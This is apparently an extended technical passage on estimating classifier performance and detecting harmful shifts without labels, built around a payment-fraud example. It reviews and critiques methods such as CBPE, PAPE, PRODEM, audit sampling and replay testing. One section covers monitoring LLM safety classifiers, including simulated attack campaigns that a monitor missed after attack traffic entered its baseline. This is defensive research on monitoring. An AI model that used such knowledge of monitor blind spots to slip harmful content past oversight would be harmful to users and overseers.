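Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement differently. Their method, D3M, generates many slightly different versions of the model's last layer and records the highest share of cases on which any one version disagrees with the deployed model. It raises an alarm when this share is unusually high compared with ordinary data. They prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and resists false alarms from harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and the true labels.

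Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the deployed model makes mistakes, and raise an alarm when the share of likely mistakes grows. The second model doesn't have to be very accurate. In their tests it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but could still identify 40% to 90% of the cases with large errors. Their limit on false alarms holds if cases that the second model wrongly flags don't become more common than in the baseline data, and they found only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings.

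The assumption protects against false alarms but doesn't ensure detection. The researchers created their shifts by removing groups of cases from the training data and gradually bringing them back, so the weak spots existed from the start. A second model trained on the payment company's old mistakes would have learned that small grocery purchases are easy to classify, so it would keep predicting few mistakes after fraudsters moved to those purchases.

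Zhang and colleagues avoid such assumptions by adding a few true labels in every period. Another model guesses labels for all the other cases, and the true labels correct for its mistakes:

estimated error rate = error rate by guessed labels + (true error rate − error rate by guessed labels, both on the labelled cases)

Suppose the payment company's error rate is 1.2% when calculated from guessed labels. On the payments that also have true labels, the guessed labels give 1.0% and the true labels give 1.6%. Adding the difference gives a corrected estimate of 1.2 + (1.6 − 1.0) = 1.8%. Poor guesses make the estimate noisier but do not bias it, and the limit on false alarms holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift. The labelled cases must represent current payments, so the alerts that investigators already review would not be enough.

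## Estimating the matrix without labels

An alarm on inputs or scores alerts the payment company to a change but doesn't measure recall or precision. Several methods estimate the whole confusion matrix, or the number of mistakes, before any labels arrive. Because the inputs alone can't reveal every failure, each method has to assume that something has stayed the same, and its estimates can look just as precise when that assumption is wrong.

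### Adding up the scores

The most direct method adds up calibrated scores, which Dervovic and Cashmore used to fill in missing labels. A payment scored 0.9 counts as 0.9 of a fraud and 0.1 of a legitimate payment. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, call this confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE). For five payments and a threshold of 0.5, it works like this:

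| Score | Decision | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Alert | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | – |
| 0.8 | Alert | 0.8 | 0.2 | – | – |
| 0.6 | Alert | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | – |
| 0.3 | Pass | – | – | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | Pass | – | – | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected total | | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Expected precision is 2.3 / 3, or 76.7%, and expected accuracy is 3.9 / 5, or 78%. Recall is roughly 2.3 / 2.7, or 85.2%. The recall figure is approximate because the total number of frauds is uncertain, and the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages.

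The method gets an exact answer by calculating the probability of each possible count. The chance that all three alerts are frauds is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 43.2%. The chances of two, one and no frauds are 44.4%, 11.6% and 0.8%. For the two passed payments, the chances of no, one and two missed frauds are 63%, 34% and 3%. Combining every pair of counts gives the full distribution of recall. If recall counts as zero when there are no frauds, it has a 62.5% chance of being 100%, and its average is 87.1%.

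The difference between the quick and exact figures soon becomes negligible as the window grows. In simulations by Kivimäki and colleagues, it averaged less than 0.1 percentage points for windows of 100 cases. They recommend the quick formula for windows of 500 or more when nobody needs a confidence interval. In their simulations of classifiers with calibrated scores, the 95% intervals contained the true value in about 95% of windows or slightly more.

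The payment company can't use its raw scores for this. Every alert has a score of at least 0.70, so CBPE would estimate precision at 70% or higher, when it is 44.7%. The company must first fit a calibration map on older, labelled payments, which replaces each raw score with the share of payments with that score that turned out to be fraudulent. On an ordinary day, the corrected scores then add up to about 800 for the alerts and 200 for the passed payments.

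### How the estimates held up

Kivimäki and colleagues trained a classifier on each of eight public datasets from TableShift, a collection made for studying shifts. They drew 1,000 windows of 500 cases from data like the training data and 1,000 from shifted data. On the familiar data, the reported error was below two percentage points for every dataset and measure. On the shifted data, it depended mostly on whether the scores were still calibrated. The table shows five of the eight datasets, with all figures in percentage points:

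| Shifted dataset | Calibration error | Error in accuracy | Error in precision | Error in recall | Error in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Diabetes | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Income | 5.7 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Hypertension | 14.8 | 6.2 | 11.4 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| ASSISTments (online tutoring) | 31.9 | 31.6 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 26.2 |

The ASSISTments classifier's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6%, but CBPE estimated it at about 90%, so someone watching the estimate would have seen only a small drop.

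The hypertension row shows why F1 is a poor check on this method. The estimates of precision and recall were both far from the true values, but their errors cancelled, so the F1 estimate was almost exactly right.

The paper calls these figures mean absolute errors, but some look too small. In a window of 500 cases, chance moves accuracy by about a percentage point, so a mean absolute error of 0.1 points is implausible. The figures are probably average errors in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so the error in a single window can be much larger. For the shifted unemployment data, where 5.2% of cases are positive, the paper gives a spread of 15 points (two standard deviations) for the error in recall. The payment company has far more positives per day than the 26 or so in such a window, so its estimates would be less noisy.

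Across the datasets, calibration error correlated at 0.96 with the error in estimated accuracy and 0.98 with the error in estimated precision, but only 0.20 with the error in estimated recall. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, had already found a strong link for accuracy. The weak link for recall may be due largely to ASSISTments, where recall was easy to estimate because the classifier marked nearly everything as positive. Still, a company can't assume that a small calibration error means a good estimate of recall, especially for a rare class. If the payment company's scores are too low by an average of 0.1 percentage points, the estimated number of frauds is 100 too low in 100,000 payments. If all 100 are among the passed payments, estimated accuracy is wrong by only 0.1 points, but estimated recall is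 80% when actual recall is 72.7%.

CBPE did less well in an independent test. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for three conditions on each of three chest X-ray collections, then applied them to the other two. CBPE estimated accuracy acceptably well and recall much less well, and it "failed dramatically" for precision and F1. They attribute this to poor calibration. They tried two recalibration techniques in early experiments, but found no clear improvement and left them out of the comparison.

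Their own method doesn't need calibrated scores. The payment company's older alerts had a known precision of 44.7%, so the method would find the score that 44.7% of them exceed. If 40% of this month's alerts exceed that score, the estimated precision is 40%. The method does the same for passed payments, with a separate cut-off, and fills in the matrix from the two results. It did best on average on the real X-ray collections.

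In a simulated shift, however, it and the other methods all overestimated the classifier's performance. The researchers added white bars to images so that the bars usually indicated disease, which taught the classifier to rely on them. They then tested it on images where the bars were increasingly misleading. The methods' estimates fell as performance declined, but not far enough, because the classifier remained too confident on the misleading images.

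### Recalibrating for a new mix of cases

Scores can lose their calibration even if the fraud rate for each kind of payment stays the same. Suppose 80% of the payments scored 0.3 are domestic and 20% are foreign. If 25% of the domestic payments and 50% of the foreign ones are fraudulent, the overall fraud rate is 30% and the score is calibrated. In August, half of the payments with this score are foreign. The fraud rate at this score is now 37.5%, but CBPE still counts each payment as 0.3 of a fraud, so it underestimates the number of frauds.

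Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct for this with a method called PAPE:

1. Collect older payments with labels and current payments without labels.
2. Train a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. Its output *h* is the probability that a payment with given inputs comes from the current group.
3. Give each older payment the weight (number of older payments / number of current payments) × h / (1 − h).
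4. Fit a new calibration map on the older payments, using these weights.
5. Apply the map to the current scores and add them up as in CBPE.

In the August example, older foreign payments get a weight of 50 / 20 = 2.5 and domestic ones 50 / 80 = 0.625. The weighted fraud rate is 37.5%, so the map changes a score of 0.3 to 0.375. The classifier's decisions stay the same, because PAPE uses the new scores only for the estimate.

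Białek and colleagues tested the method on US census data, with five prediction tasks such as income and employment. They trained models on data from 2015, used labelled data from 2016 as the reference and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018. This gave 959 combinations of model and dataset, and 36,557 batches of 2,000 cases. They divided each error by the standard error for a batch of that size, so an error of 1 is as large as typical chance variation:

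| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume performance has not changed | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Apply the weights directly to old results | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If performance had been stable, assuming no change would still have given an error of about 0.8, because each batch varies by chance. PAPE therefore comes close to the best one could expect, but CBPE isn't far behind. PAPE's advantage was greatest when performance had changed a lot. When performance had changed by less than two standard errors, assuming no change was accurate enough. Three of the paper's four authors work at NannyML, which makes monitoring software. Census data also change more slowly than fraud does.

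Białek and colleagues prove that PAPE's error in estimating accuracy and precision, apart from chance variation, is no larger than the remaining calibration error. The proof doesn't cover F1. PAPE has no basis for weighting payments of a kind absent from the older data, such as those made through a new payment app. It works best with few inputs, because the second classifier needs more data to estimate the weights when there are more inputs.

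### Frauds that score low

Neither method can count frauds that look harmless. Suppose fraudsters find a type of payment that the classifier scores at 0.02 and send 50 of them a day. The score may be perfectly calibrated on past data, where 2 in 100 such payments were fraudulent, but CBPE adds only 50 × 0.02 = 1 expected miss for the 50 new frauds. Estimated recall falls from 80% to 79.9%, while true recall falls to 76.2%.

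PAPE gives nearly the same answer. Its weights reflect how common each kind of payment has become, and 50 more payments in 100,000 hardly change that. Even if the payments became much more common, PAPE would still use a 2% fraud rate for them.

The confidence interval doesn't help either, because it covers only chance variation, like the range from Dervovic and Cashmore's random draws. Here it would exclude the true value. Kivimäki and colleagues name fraud detection as a typical setting for concept shift, and they give no guarantee for CBPE under such shift.

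Label shift also breaks the calibration. If the number of frauds doubles and the new ones look like the earlier ones, a payment with a calibrated score of 0.70 now has about an 82% chance of being fraudulent. CBPE would underestimate the increase in fraud. When Flühmann and colleagues varied the share of X-rays showing disease from 5% to 95%, every method they tested had trouble, including their own.

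### Estimating prevalence from the alert rate

For pure label shift there is a simpler method, which needs no calibrated scores. If prevalence is *p*, recall is *r* and the false positive rate is *f*, the alert rate *q* is

q = p × r + (1 − p) × f

The company knows *q* at once and has *r* and *f* from its last mature confusion matrix. Solving for prevalence gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

On an ordinary day, the estimated fraud rate is (1.79% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 1%. If alerts rise to 2,580 a day, the estimate is (2.58% − 1%) / 79% = 2%, which matches the earlier example where fraud doubled. The company can then fill in the whole table, with 1,600 true positives, 400 false negatives and 980 false positives.

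*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) develops this calculation for any number of classes by inverting the old confusion matrix. Its example is a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, the classifier suddenly marks 5% of patients as positive. If its recall is 60% and its false positive rate is 0.04%, the formula gives a prevalence of about 8.3%, so counting the positive predictions would miss a large part of the outbreak.

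The estimate provably approaches the true prevalence as the data grow, under three conditions. Positives and negatives must each look as they did in the old data, every class must appear in that data, and the old matrix must be invertible. With two classes, the last condition means that recall and the false positive rate must differ. The closer these two rates are, the more the division magnifies any error in the alert rate. At the payment company they are far apart, and chance variation in a day's alerts changes the estimated number of frauds by only about 53.

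An outdated false positive rate causes a larger error. If the rate rises from 1% to 1.1% while fraud stays the same, the company gets 1,889 alerts, and the formula gives 1,125 frauds instead of 1,000.

The method also wastes information by treating a payment just above the threshold like one with the highest possible score. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compares it with a method that finds the prevalence that best fits all the scores. With calibrated scores, that method's mean squared error could be two to ten times lower. Using the scores makes the estimate less noisy, but both methods still assume label shift.

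### One alert count, two explanations

Because the formula takes recall from the old matrix, it can never show that recall has fallen. In the earlier comparison, the company had 1,395 alerts a day when fraud halved and 1,390 when recall halved. The daily number of alerts varies by about 37 by chance, so a difference of five means nothing. The last column shows what the formula gives in the second case:

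| | Fraud halves | Recall halves | Estimate when recall halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,395 | 1,390 | 1,390 |
| Frauds | 500 | 1,000 | 494 |
| True positives | 400 | 400 | 395 |
| False negatives | 100 | 600 | 99 |
| Precision | 28.7% | 28.8% | 28.4% |
| Recall | 80% | 40% | 80% |

With this formula, a failing classifier looks like a fall in fraud. Investigators would confirm that about 28% of the alerts are fraudulent, as the method predicts, and the company might take this as evidence that the rest of the table is correct too. The 500 false negatives missing from the estimate would show up only in cardholders' reports or in a random sample of passed payments.

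Choosing between covariate shift and label shift is equally difficult. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that the same labelled data from before the shift and unlabelled inputs from after it are compatible with one error rate under covariate shift and another under label shift, so a method that estimates the error correctly in one case will get it wrong in the other.

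For example, suppose the classifier's inputs distinguish only two kinds of payment, and it flags one kind and passes the other. Alerts rise from 1,790 to 2,580. If this is label shift, frauds have doubled, precision has risen to 62.0%, and recall is still 80%. If it is covariate shift, the flagged kind has become more common but no riskier, so precision is still 44.7% and recall has risen to 85.3%. The company would see the same payments in both cases, so it needs outside knowledge, such as news of a breach at a retailer, to decide which estimate to use.

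### Predicting the classifier's mistakes

Another approach is to train a second model on the classifier's past mistakes. PRODEM, developed by Sethi and colleagues at Mastercard, does this for fraud. Fraud classifiers have to run quickly, so they are fairly simple, but a model that only monitors them can be larger and slower. PRODEM's second model takes the same inputs as the classifier and is trained both to reproduce its scores and to predict its errors. When the second model predicts an error, an alert counts as a false positive and a passed payment counts as a false negative. All other decisions count as correct.

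Sethi and colleagues used two datasets from a payment network, one with more than three million card transactions a month and the other with about five million accounts. They trained the fraud classifier on the first two months and the second model on the classifier's mistakes in the third, then tested both on the next six months. On the transactions, 66% of the errors the second model predicted were real, and it found 64% of all errors. On the accounts, the figures were 68% and 65%. The better of two simple methods based on the classifier's uncertainty reached about 50% on both.

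Predictions of this quality can still give a good estimate of the total number of errors. If the payment company's classifier makes 1,190 errors a day, a second model with the transaction figures would flag about 1,154 payments. Only 762 of these would be real errors, but the 392 false flags nearly offset the 428 errors it misses. The total stays accurate only while false flags and missed errors balance.

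PRODEM raised its alarm in the fourth test month on both datasets, while the other label-free methods raised theirs in the fifth or sixth. The table compares PRODEM's estimates with the real changes from the first test month to the sixth. The value detection rate is recall weighted by amount, or the share of the money lost to fraud that the classifier catches.

| Dataset | Measure | Estimated change | Real change |
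|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | False positives | +170% | +201% |
| Transactions | Value detection rate | −34.1% | −55.6% |
| Accounts | False positives | +144% | +173% |
| Accounts | Value detection rate | −51.3% | −32.4% |

The estimates had the right direction every time, and those for false positives were reasonably close. The estimates for detected fraud were much worse, too optimistic on one dataset and too pessimistic on the other. The paper's definition of them is also a problem because the formula, as printed, divides by the value of all true frauds, which nobody knows before the labels arrive.

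The experiment's timing is also optimistic, because with label delays of up to six months, a company might not have all the labels for the third month until the ninth, by which time the test was over. In practice, the company would have to train the second model on older mistakes. Both classifiers also got much worse, so the results can't show how often PRODEM would raise a false alarm about a classifier that was still working well.

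### Screening language-model traffic

Companies that offer chatbots often use a safety classifier to screen each request and response and block those it judges unsafe. The share of blocked items is easy to chart but is a poor measure of the harm that gets through. Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 items a day and blocks 500. If attackers send another 100 harmful items and the classifier passes them all, it still blocks 500, and the block rate falls from 5% to 4.95%.

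The scores may not help much either, because the classifier can be confident that a harmful item is safe. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (RCV; Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) therefore uses the classifier's activations. A safety classifier is usually a language model with further training, and its activations can contain information that its verdict doesn't reflect. In RCV, two small models take these activations as input and estimate the chance that a verdict is wrong. One handles passed items, where the only possible error is missed harm, and the other handles blocked items, where the only possible error is blocking something harmless.

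The activations contained more information than the scores. In one test with the classifier Llama-Guard-3, RCV caught 35% of the unsafe items that the classifier had passed, while a version that used only the classifier's score caught 10%.

For monitoring, RCV counts the verdicts whose estimated chance of being correct is below 95%, and those below 50%, with separate counts for passed and blocked items. It uses a form of cumulative sum to raise an alarm if any of these four counts stays above its normal level. This requires no labels from current traffic, only older examples labelled according to the company's own policy. In the experiments, a language model labelled the examples, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of the items in the dataset used for monitoring.

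To test detection, Sandoval and Topcu left ten categories of harm out of RCV's training and added them to ordinary traffic one at a time. The share of added items rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They ran each of these ten "attack campaigns" ten times with Llama-Guard-3, and RCV raised an alarm in all 100 runs. The median attack rate at the time of the alarm was 11.5%, and the medians for individual categories ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%. About 420 attack items had arrived by the time the rate reached 11.5%. A smaller campaign at a constant rate, say 1% of traffic, would be a harder test.

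RCV also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs without an attack. A much simpler monitor, which applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to the scores, detected all 100 campaigns as well. It was a little slower, with a median attack rate of 13.4%, but had no false alarms. For detection alone, the simpler monitor seems at least as good, but RCV can also correct individual verdicts.

Sandoval and Topcu use "adherence" for the share of verdicts that agree with the company's policy, and they state their monitor's limit: "Changes in adherence that leave these event rates unchanged can remain undetected." This happened in a further experiment with several successive campaigns. After each alarm, the researchers updated RCV with a few hundred new labels and added the attack to the baseline of normal traffic. In two of the five sequences, a later campaign raised no alarm, although RCV had always detected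 the same category of harm in otherwise clean traffic. By then, attack material made up 54% of the baseline in one sequence and 43% in the other. Only an alarm prompts anyone to collect labels, so there were none to show whether the missed campaigns did harm.

The campaigns were simulated and not designed to evade the monitor. Detection was tested on only one classifier. A company that accesses its safety classifier through an outside provider usually can't see the activations and would have to rely on scores.

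### A sequential test with predicted errors

PRODEM and RCV set their alarm limits by rule of thumb or simulation. Amoukou and colleagues also use a second model to predict errors, but they adapt the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which stays valid however often the company checks it. They first choose a cut-off above which a predicted error counts as a likely mistake. Using older labelled data, they pick the cut-off that finds the most real mistakes while keeping the share of flagged cases that are false to at most 20%.

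Suppose the second model flags 10% of older cases, of which 8 percentage points are real mistakes and 2 are cases flagged wrongly. Later, it flags 14% of new cases. The test subtracts the earlier 2 points of wrong flags, which leaves 12%, and compares this with the earlier 8%. It raises an alarm if the difference exceeds the margins for chance variation and any increase the company will tolerate.

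The subtraction relies on the assumption that wrongly flagged cases don't become more common. If the false share has risen from 2 to 6 points, the classifier makes no more mistakes than before and the alarm is false.

The test detected 83% of the harmful shifts simulated in four datasets, and 11% of its alarms were false. The original test, applied to the predicted errors without a cut-off, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The cut-off helps because the second model is better at identifying large errors than at predicting their size.

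Real shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained an income classifier for each US state on 2014 census data and applied it to data from the other states and Puerto Rico for 2014 to 2018. The test detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The version without a cut-off detected 1%. Even a small increase in the error rate counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may not have mattered much. An alarm from this test is therefore fairly good evidence of a harmful shift, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that no harmful shift occurred.

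### What each method assumes

| Method | What has to stay the same | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| CBPE | A score of 0.3 still means a 30% chance of fraud | Any shift that changes this, including label shift and frauds that score low |
| PAPE | Payments with the same inputs are as risky as before | Concept shift, or payments of a kind absent from the older data |
| Inverting the old matrix | Recall and the false positive rate | A classifier that starts to miss more fraud, or a rise in false alerts |
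| PRODEM | New mistakes resemble the old ones | Concept shift that causes a new kind of mistake |
| RCV | Wrong verdicts still leave recognisable signs in the activations | Harm that doesn't raise the counts of doubtful verdicts |
| Sequential test by Amoukou and colleagues | The share of cases wrongly flagged as mistakes doesn't rise | More correct decisions that look like mistakes (false alarms), or mistakes that the second model doesn't recognise (missed shifts) |

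## Checking a random sample and testing the monitor

Unlike any label-free estimate, an audit sample doesn't require something about the payments or the classifier to have stayed the same. The company picks current payments by a known random rule and investigators determine whether each one was fraudulent, so they can find fraud even when the classifier gave it a very low score and the cardholder never noticed it.

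### How weighting restores the matrix

Investigators already review every alert, so the company only has to add some passed payments. Suppose they review a random 1% of the 98,210, or 982 a day. Each of these had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so it stands for 100 payments. In general,

estimated count in a cell = sum of 1 / (chance of selection) over the reviewed cases in that cell

On a typical day this gives:

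| | Reviewed | Weight | Frauds found | Legitimate payments found | Estimated frauds | Estimated legitimate payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,790 | 1 | 800 | 990 | 800 | 990 |
| Passed payments | 982 | 100 | 2 | 980 | 200 | 98,010 |

These are the four cells of the full matrix. The company has them as soon as the investigators finish their calls, and it doesn't need a reporting curve or calibrated scores to get them.

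The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. The number of frauds in the sample has a mean of two and a standard deviation of about 1.4, and each represents 100 misses, so the estimate of 200 misses has a standard error of about 140. The sample contains no fraud on one day in seven, and estimated recall is then 100%. Equally often, it contains four or more, and estimated recall is 66.7% or less. Averaging over 30 days reduces the standard error of recall to about two percentage points. A sample of this size can therefore check monthly recall but is too noisy for a daily alarm.

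The extra reviews also add 55% to the workload of the investigators, who have to check about 490 passed payments for each fraud they find. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which investigators could check only 100 cards a day and normally took the riskiest. When five of the 100 daily checks went to random transactions, the system found significantly fewer frauds. About 0.2% of the transactions were fraudulent, so five random checks a day would find a fraud roughly once in 100 days, too rarely for the sample to measure much.

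An audit sample is no longer random if an investigator picks an easier case when a cardholder doesn't answer. Wrongly confirming one legitimate payment as fraud adds 100 to the estimated number of missed frauds, so a second person should check every fraud found among the passed payments.

### Reviewing more of the likely misses

The company can learn more from the same 982 reviews by dividing the passed payments into groups, or strata, and reviewing a larger share where it expects more fraud. Scores are a reasonable guide to where that is. In Carcillo and colleagues' data, 0.13% of all cards were fraudulent, compared with 23% of those scoring above 0.95.

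Assume that the 2,000 highest-scored passed payments contain 150 of the 200 misses. If investigators review 500 of these, each counts for four. The other 482 reviews cover the remaining 96,210 payments, and each counts for about 200. The standard error falls from about 140 to about 100, which would otherwise take almost twice as many reviews. Other splits give different results:

| Reviews of the 2,000 highest-scored passes | Reviews of the other 96,210 | Standard error of estimated misses | Chance that a low-scored pass is reviewed |
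|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (same share as the rest) | 962 | about 140 | 1.0% |
| 190 | 792 | about 90 | 0.8% |
| 500 | 482 | about 100 | 0.5% |
| 900 | 82 | about 240 | 0.1% |

Almost all the remaining error comes from the low-scored payments. With the 500/482 split, investigators find no low-scored fraud on 78% of days, and the estimate is about 150 misses. When they find one case, the estimate rises to about 350.

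The split also samples less of the low-scored group, where frauds that evade the classifier end up. Suppose fraudsters add 50 low-scored frauds a day that nobody reports, so the group has 100 misses a day instead of 50. With an even 1% sample, investigators would find about 18 low-scored frauds in 18 days, three standard errors above the nine the company expected. With the 500/482 split, they would need 36 days to get the same evidence.

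The best split depends on where the misses are, which the company doesn't know in advance. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) derives the best split and estimates it from a model's confidence. A bad guess makes the result noisier but doesn't invalidate it, as long as every group has some chance of review. The company can start with a guess and adjust the split after a few weeks of audits.

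Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, go a step further. They also vary the chance of selection within each group, according to how doubtful the classifier's score looks, and weight the results accordingly. They estimated the overall error rate on six datasets. The table shows how many random labels it would take to match one label chosen by each method:

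| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Groups only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Company data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The gain was large when errors were rare and the scores helped identify them. On the breast cancer data, choosing by score alone was slightly worse than choosing at random, but grouping made up for the loss. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) likewise warns that gains are limited when the model's errors are poorly predicted.

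Sampling by score band can improve the estimate of recall more than the estimate of precision. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated an evaluation of a language model that looks for a rare class in records of a central bank's talks with firms. Compared with random sampling, taking 60 cases from each of ten score bands reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 3.4 to 1.4 percentage points, and the spread of the precision estimate from 4.5 to 3.6.

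### Letting a model choose the cases

Active testing uses a model and the labels collected so far to select which cases to label next. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues point out in *Active Testing* (2021) that this biases the result unless the calculation corrects for it, because cases with uncertain predictions tend to be harder than average.

The bias can be large when fraud is rare. With the 500/482 split, investigators find about 38 frauds in 982 reviews, or 3.9%. Someone who forgot the weights and applied that percentage to all 98,210 passed payments would estimate 3,800 misses and a recall of 17%.

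With fixed groups, dividing by the chance of selection is enough. When the chances change after every label, Kossen and colleagues give the *m*-th labelled case the weight

v = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

Here *N* is the number of cases, *M* is the number of labels the company can afford, and *q* is the chance that the *m*-th choice would fall on this case. If all remaining cases are equally likely to be chosen, *q* is 1 / (N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. If this case was twice as likely to be chosen as that, and only a small share of cases get labels, the weight is about one half. The formula works only if every remaining case has some chance of being chosen, so no weight can correct for a rule that always takes the most doubtful case.

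*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that matches each new case with similar cases from the step before, and so on back to cases with known labels, then borrows those labels to estimate accuracy. When the borrowed labels contradict each other too much, the method requests true labels for the most uncertain half of the current cases and keeps the borrowed labels for the rest, so the estimate still covers all the current cases.

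The tests used three kinds of classifier on three artificial datasets that shifted gradually over 100 steps. The method requested labels 10 to 15 times, compared with 22 to 35 times when it chose the cases at random. The average error in estimated accuracy was about the same, at 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points compared with 1.6 to 3.4 for random selection. The labels were essential on one dataset, where the error without them was about 30 points.

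The method assumes that change is gradual and that similar cases in successive steps have similar labels. A new fraud scheme can violate both assumptions. If all the older payments that resemble the new frauds were legitimate, the borrowed labels are identical, the uncertainty is zero, and the method does not request a review. Carcillo and colleagues cite research showing that choosing uncertain cases can likewise miss a change far from the classifier's decision boundary, where random choice works better. The company should therefore reserve part of any review budget for random cases.

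An older method needs fewer labels because it assumes a shape for the scores. Welinder, Welling and Perona (2012), in *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration*, fit one curve to the scores of positives and another to those of negatives. With 20 random labels, they closely reproduced the precision and recall of a pedestrian detector at every threshold. The estimate was biased for a digit classifier whose scores didn't fit the curves. At the payment company, 20 random payments would contain no fraud about four times in five, so the result would depend almost entirely on the assumed curves.

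### Adding machine labels to the audit

Prediction-powered risk monitoring (PPRM), the method by Zhang and colleagues that corrects guessed labels with a few true ones, can make an audit less noisy. The full formula has a factor *η* that sets how much the estimate relies on the guesses:

estimated error rate = η × (rate by guessed labels, unlabelled cases) + (true rate − η × rate by guessed labels, both on the labelled cases)

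With *η* at zero, this is an ordinary audit. Suppose a second model marks 300 of the passed payments as fraud and is right about 120 of them. Among the 982 audited payments, investigators find two frauds, and the second model has marked three. With *η* at 0.4, the estimate is

0.4 × 300 + 100 × (2 − 0.4 × 3) = 200 misses

The standard error is about 123, compared with 140 without the second model. Relying fully on the second model, with *η* at 1, would raise it to about 161. The best *η* depends on how well the guesses track the true errors, and PPRM estimates it from earlier data. Using the classifier's own decisions as guesses would not help, because the classifier labels every passed payment legitimate.

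PPRM uses this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule, so its limit on false alarms also holds no matter how often the company checks.

In the experiments described earlier, that rule received one true label per step, while PPRM also received 15 cases with guessed labels. For images with increasing noise, the extra cases triggered the alarm at about step 760 instead of about step 800. A label-free monitor raised no alarm during the test. The paper's charts show the best achievable result using a version with true labels for all 16 cases.

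For the language model, PPRM moved the alarm from about step 530 to about step 500. Better guesses led to earlier alarms. With *η* fixed at 1, the alarm came at step 528 with guesses from a small model (Qwen2.5-VL-3B), which hardly helped, and at step 461 with guesses from GPT-4.1. Adjusting *η* moved these alarms to steps 509 and 450. Machine labels therefore saved tens of true labels per alarm in these tests, but they don't replace the audit.

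### Replaying old data

A company also needs evidence that its monitor works, but such evidence is rare. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 contain no formal evaluation and only nine report a test in live production. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 publicly documented AI failures. In 19 of them, no monitoring alarm went off, and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. That share probably exaggerates how often monitors fail, because the paper covers only incidents that did documented harm, and failures that a monitor catches early rarely lead to such harm.

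A replay runs the monitor on stored data as if the past were happening again:

1. Start the clock at an old date and load only what the company knew then, including the baseline and the reporting curve.
2. Release each prediction at its original time, with the original decision.
3. Release each label on the day it really arrived, and each correction on the day it was made.
4. Run the same code and alarm settings as in live use.
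5. Record every alarm and compare it with what the company now knows about that period.

The most damaging shortcut in a replay is to give the monitor the final labels at once. It would then have every label for the payments of 3 March on 4 March, and its detection times would be months too short. Published results don't replace a replay because, according to *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, the tests of detectors such as ADWIN and EDDM assumed that labels arrive almost immediately.

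A replay is also a good test of any correction for late labels. Prati and de Faria count each case still waiting for a label according to its calibrated probabilities. On real data, this recovered recall in some settings but only partly corrected precision and F1.

### Injecting faults of known size

Old data may contain few serious failures, and the company may not know when they began. The company can create its own failures by adding faults to a replay. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a good example, in which the developers of a monitor for particle detectors tested it by corrupting clean recordings with eight kinds of fault. They varied the severity of each kind and deliberately made several faults too subtle to detect. Some kinds never triggered the fixed limits, at any severity, because nobody had written a rule for them.

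The developers altered the raw signals instead of the final figures, which tests the whole chain. The payment company could do the same:

| Injected fault | Size | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant's country missing | 1%, 5% and 10% of payments | Recall falls by 0.5, 2.5 and 5 points. A check for missing fields should catch all three, the recall alarm only the larger two |
| First-day fraud reports withheld | 10% and 50% | One-day recall rises from 93.0% to 93.7% and 96.4%. Only the larger rise should cross an upper control limit of 95.6% |
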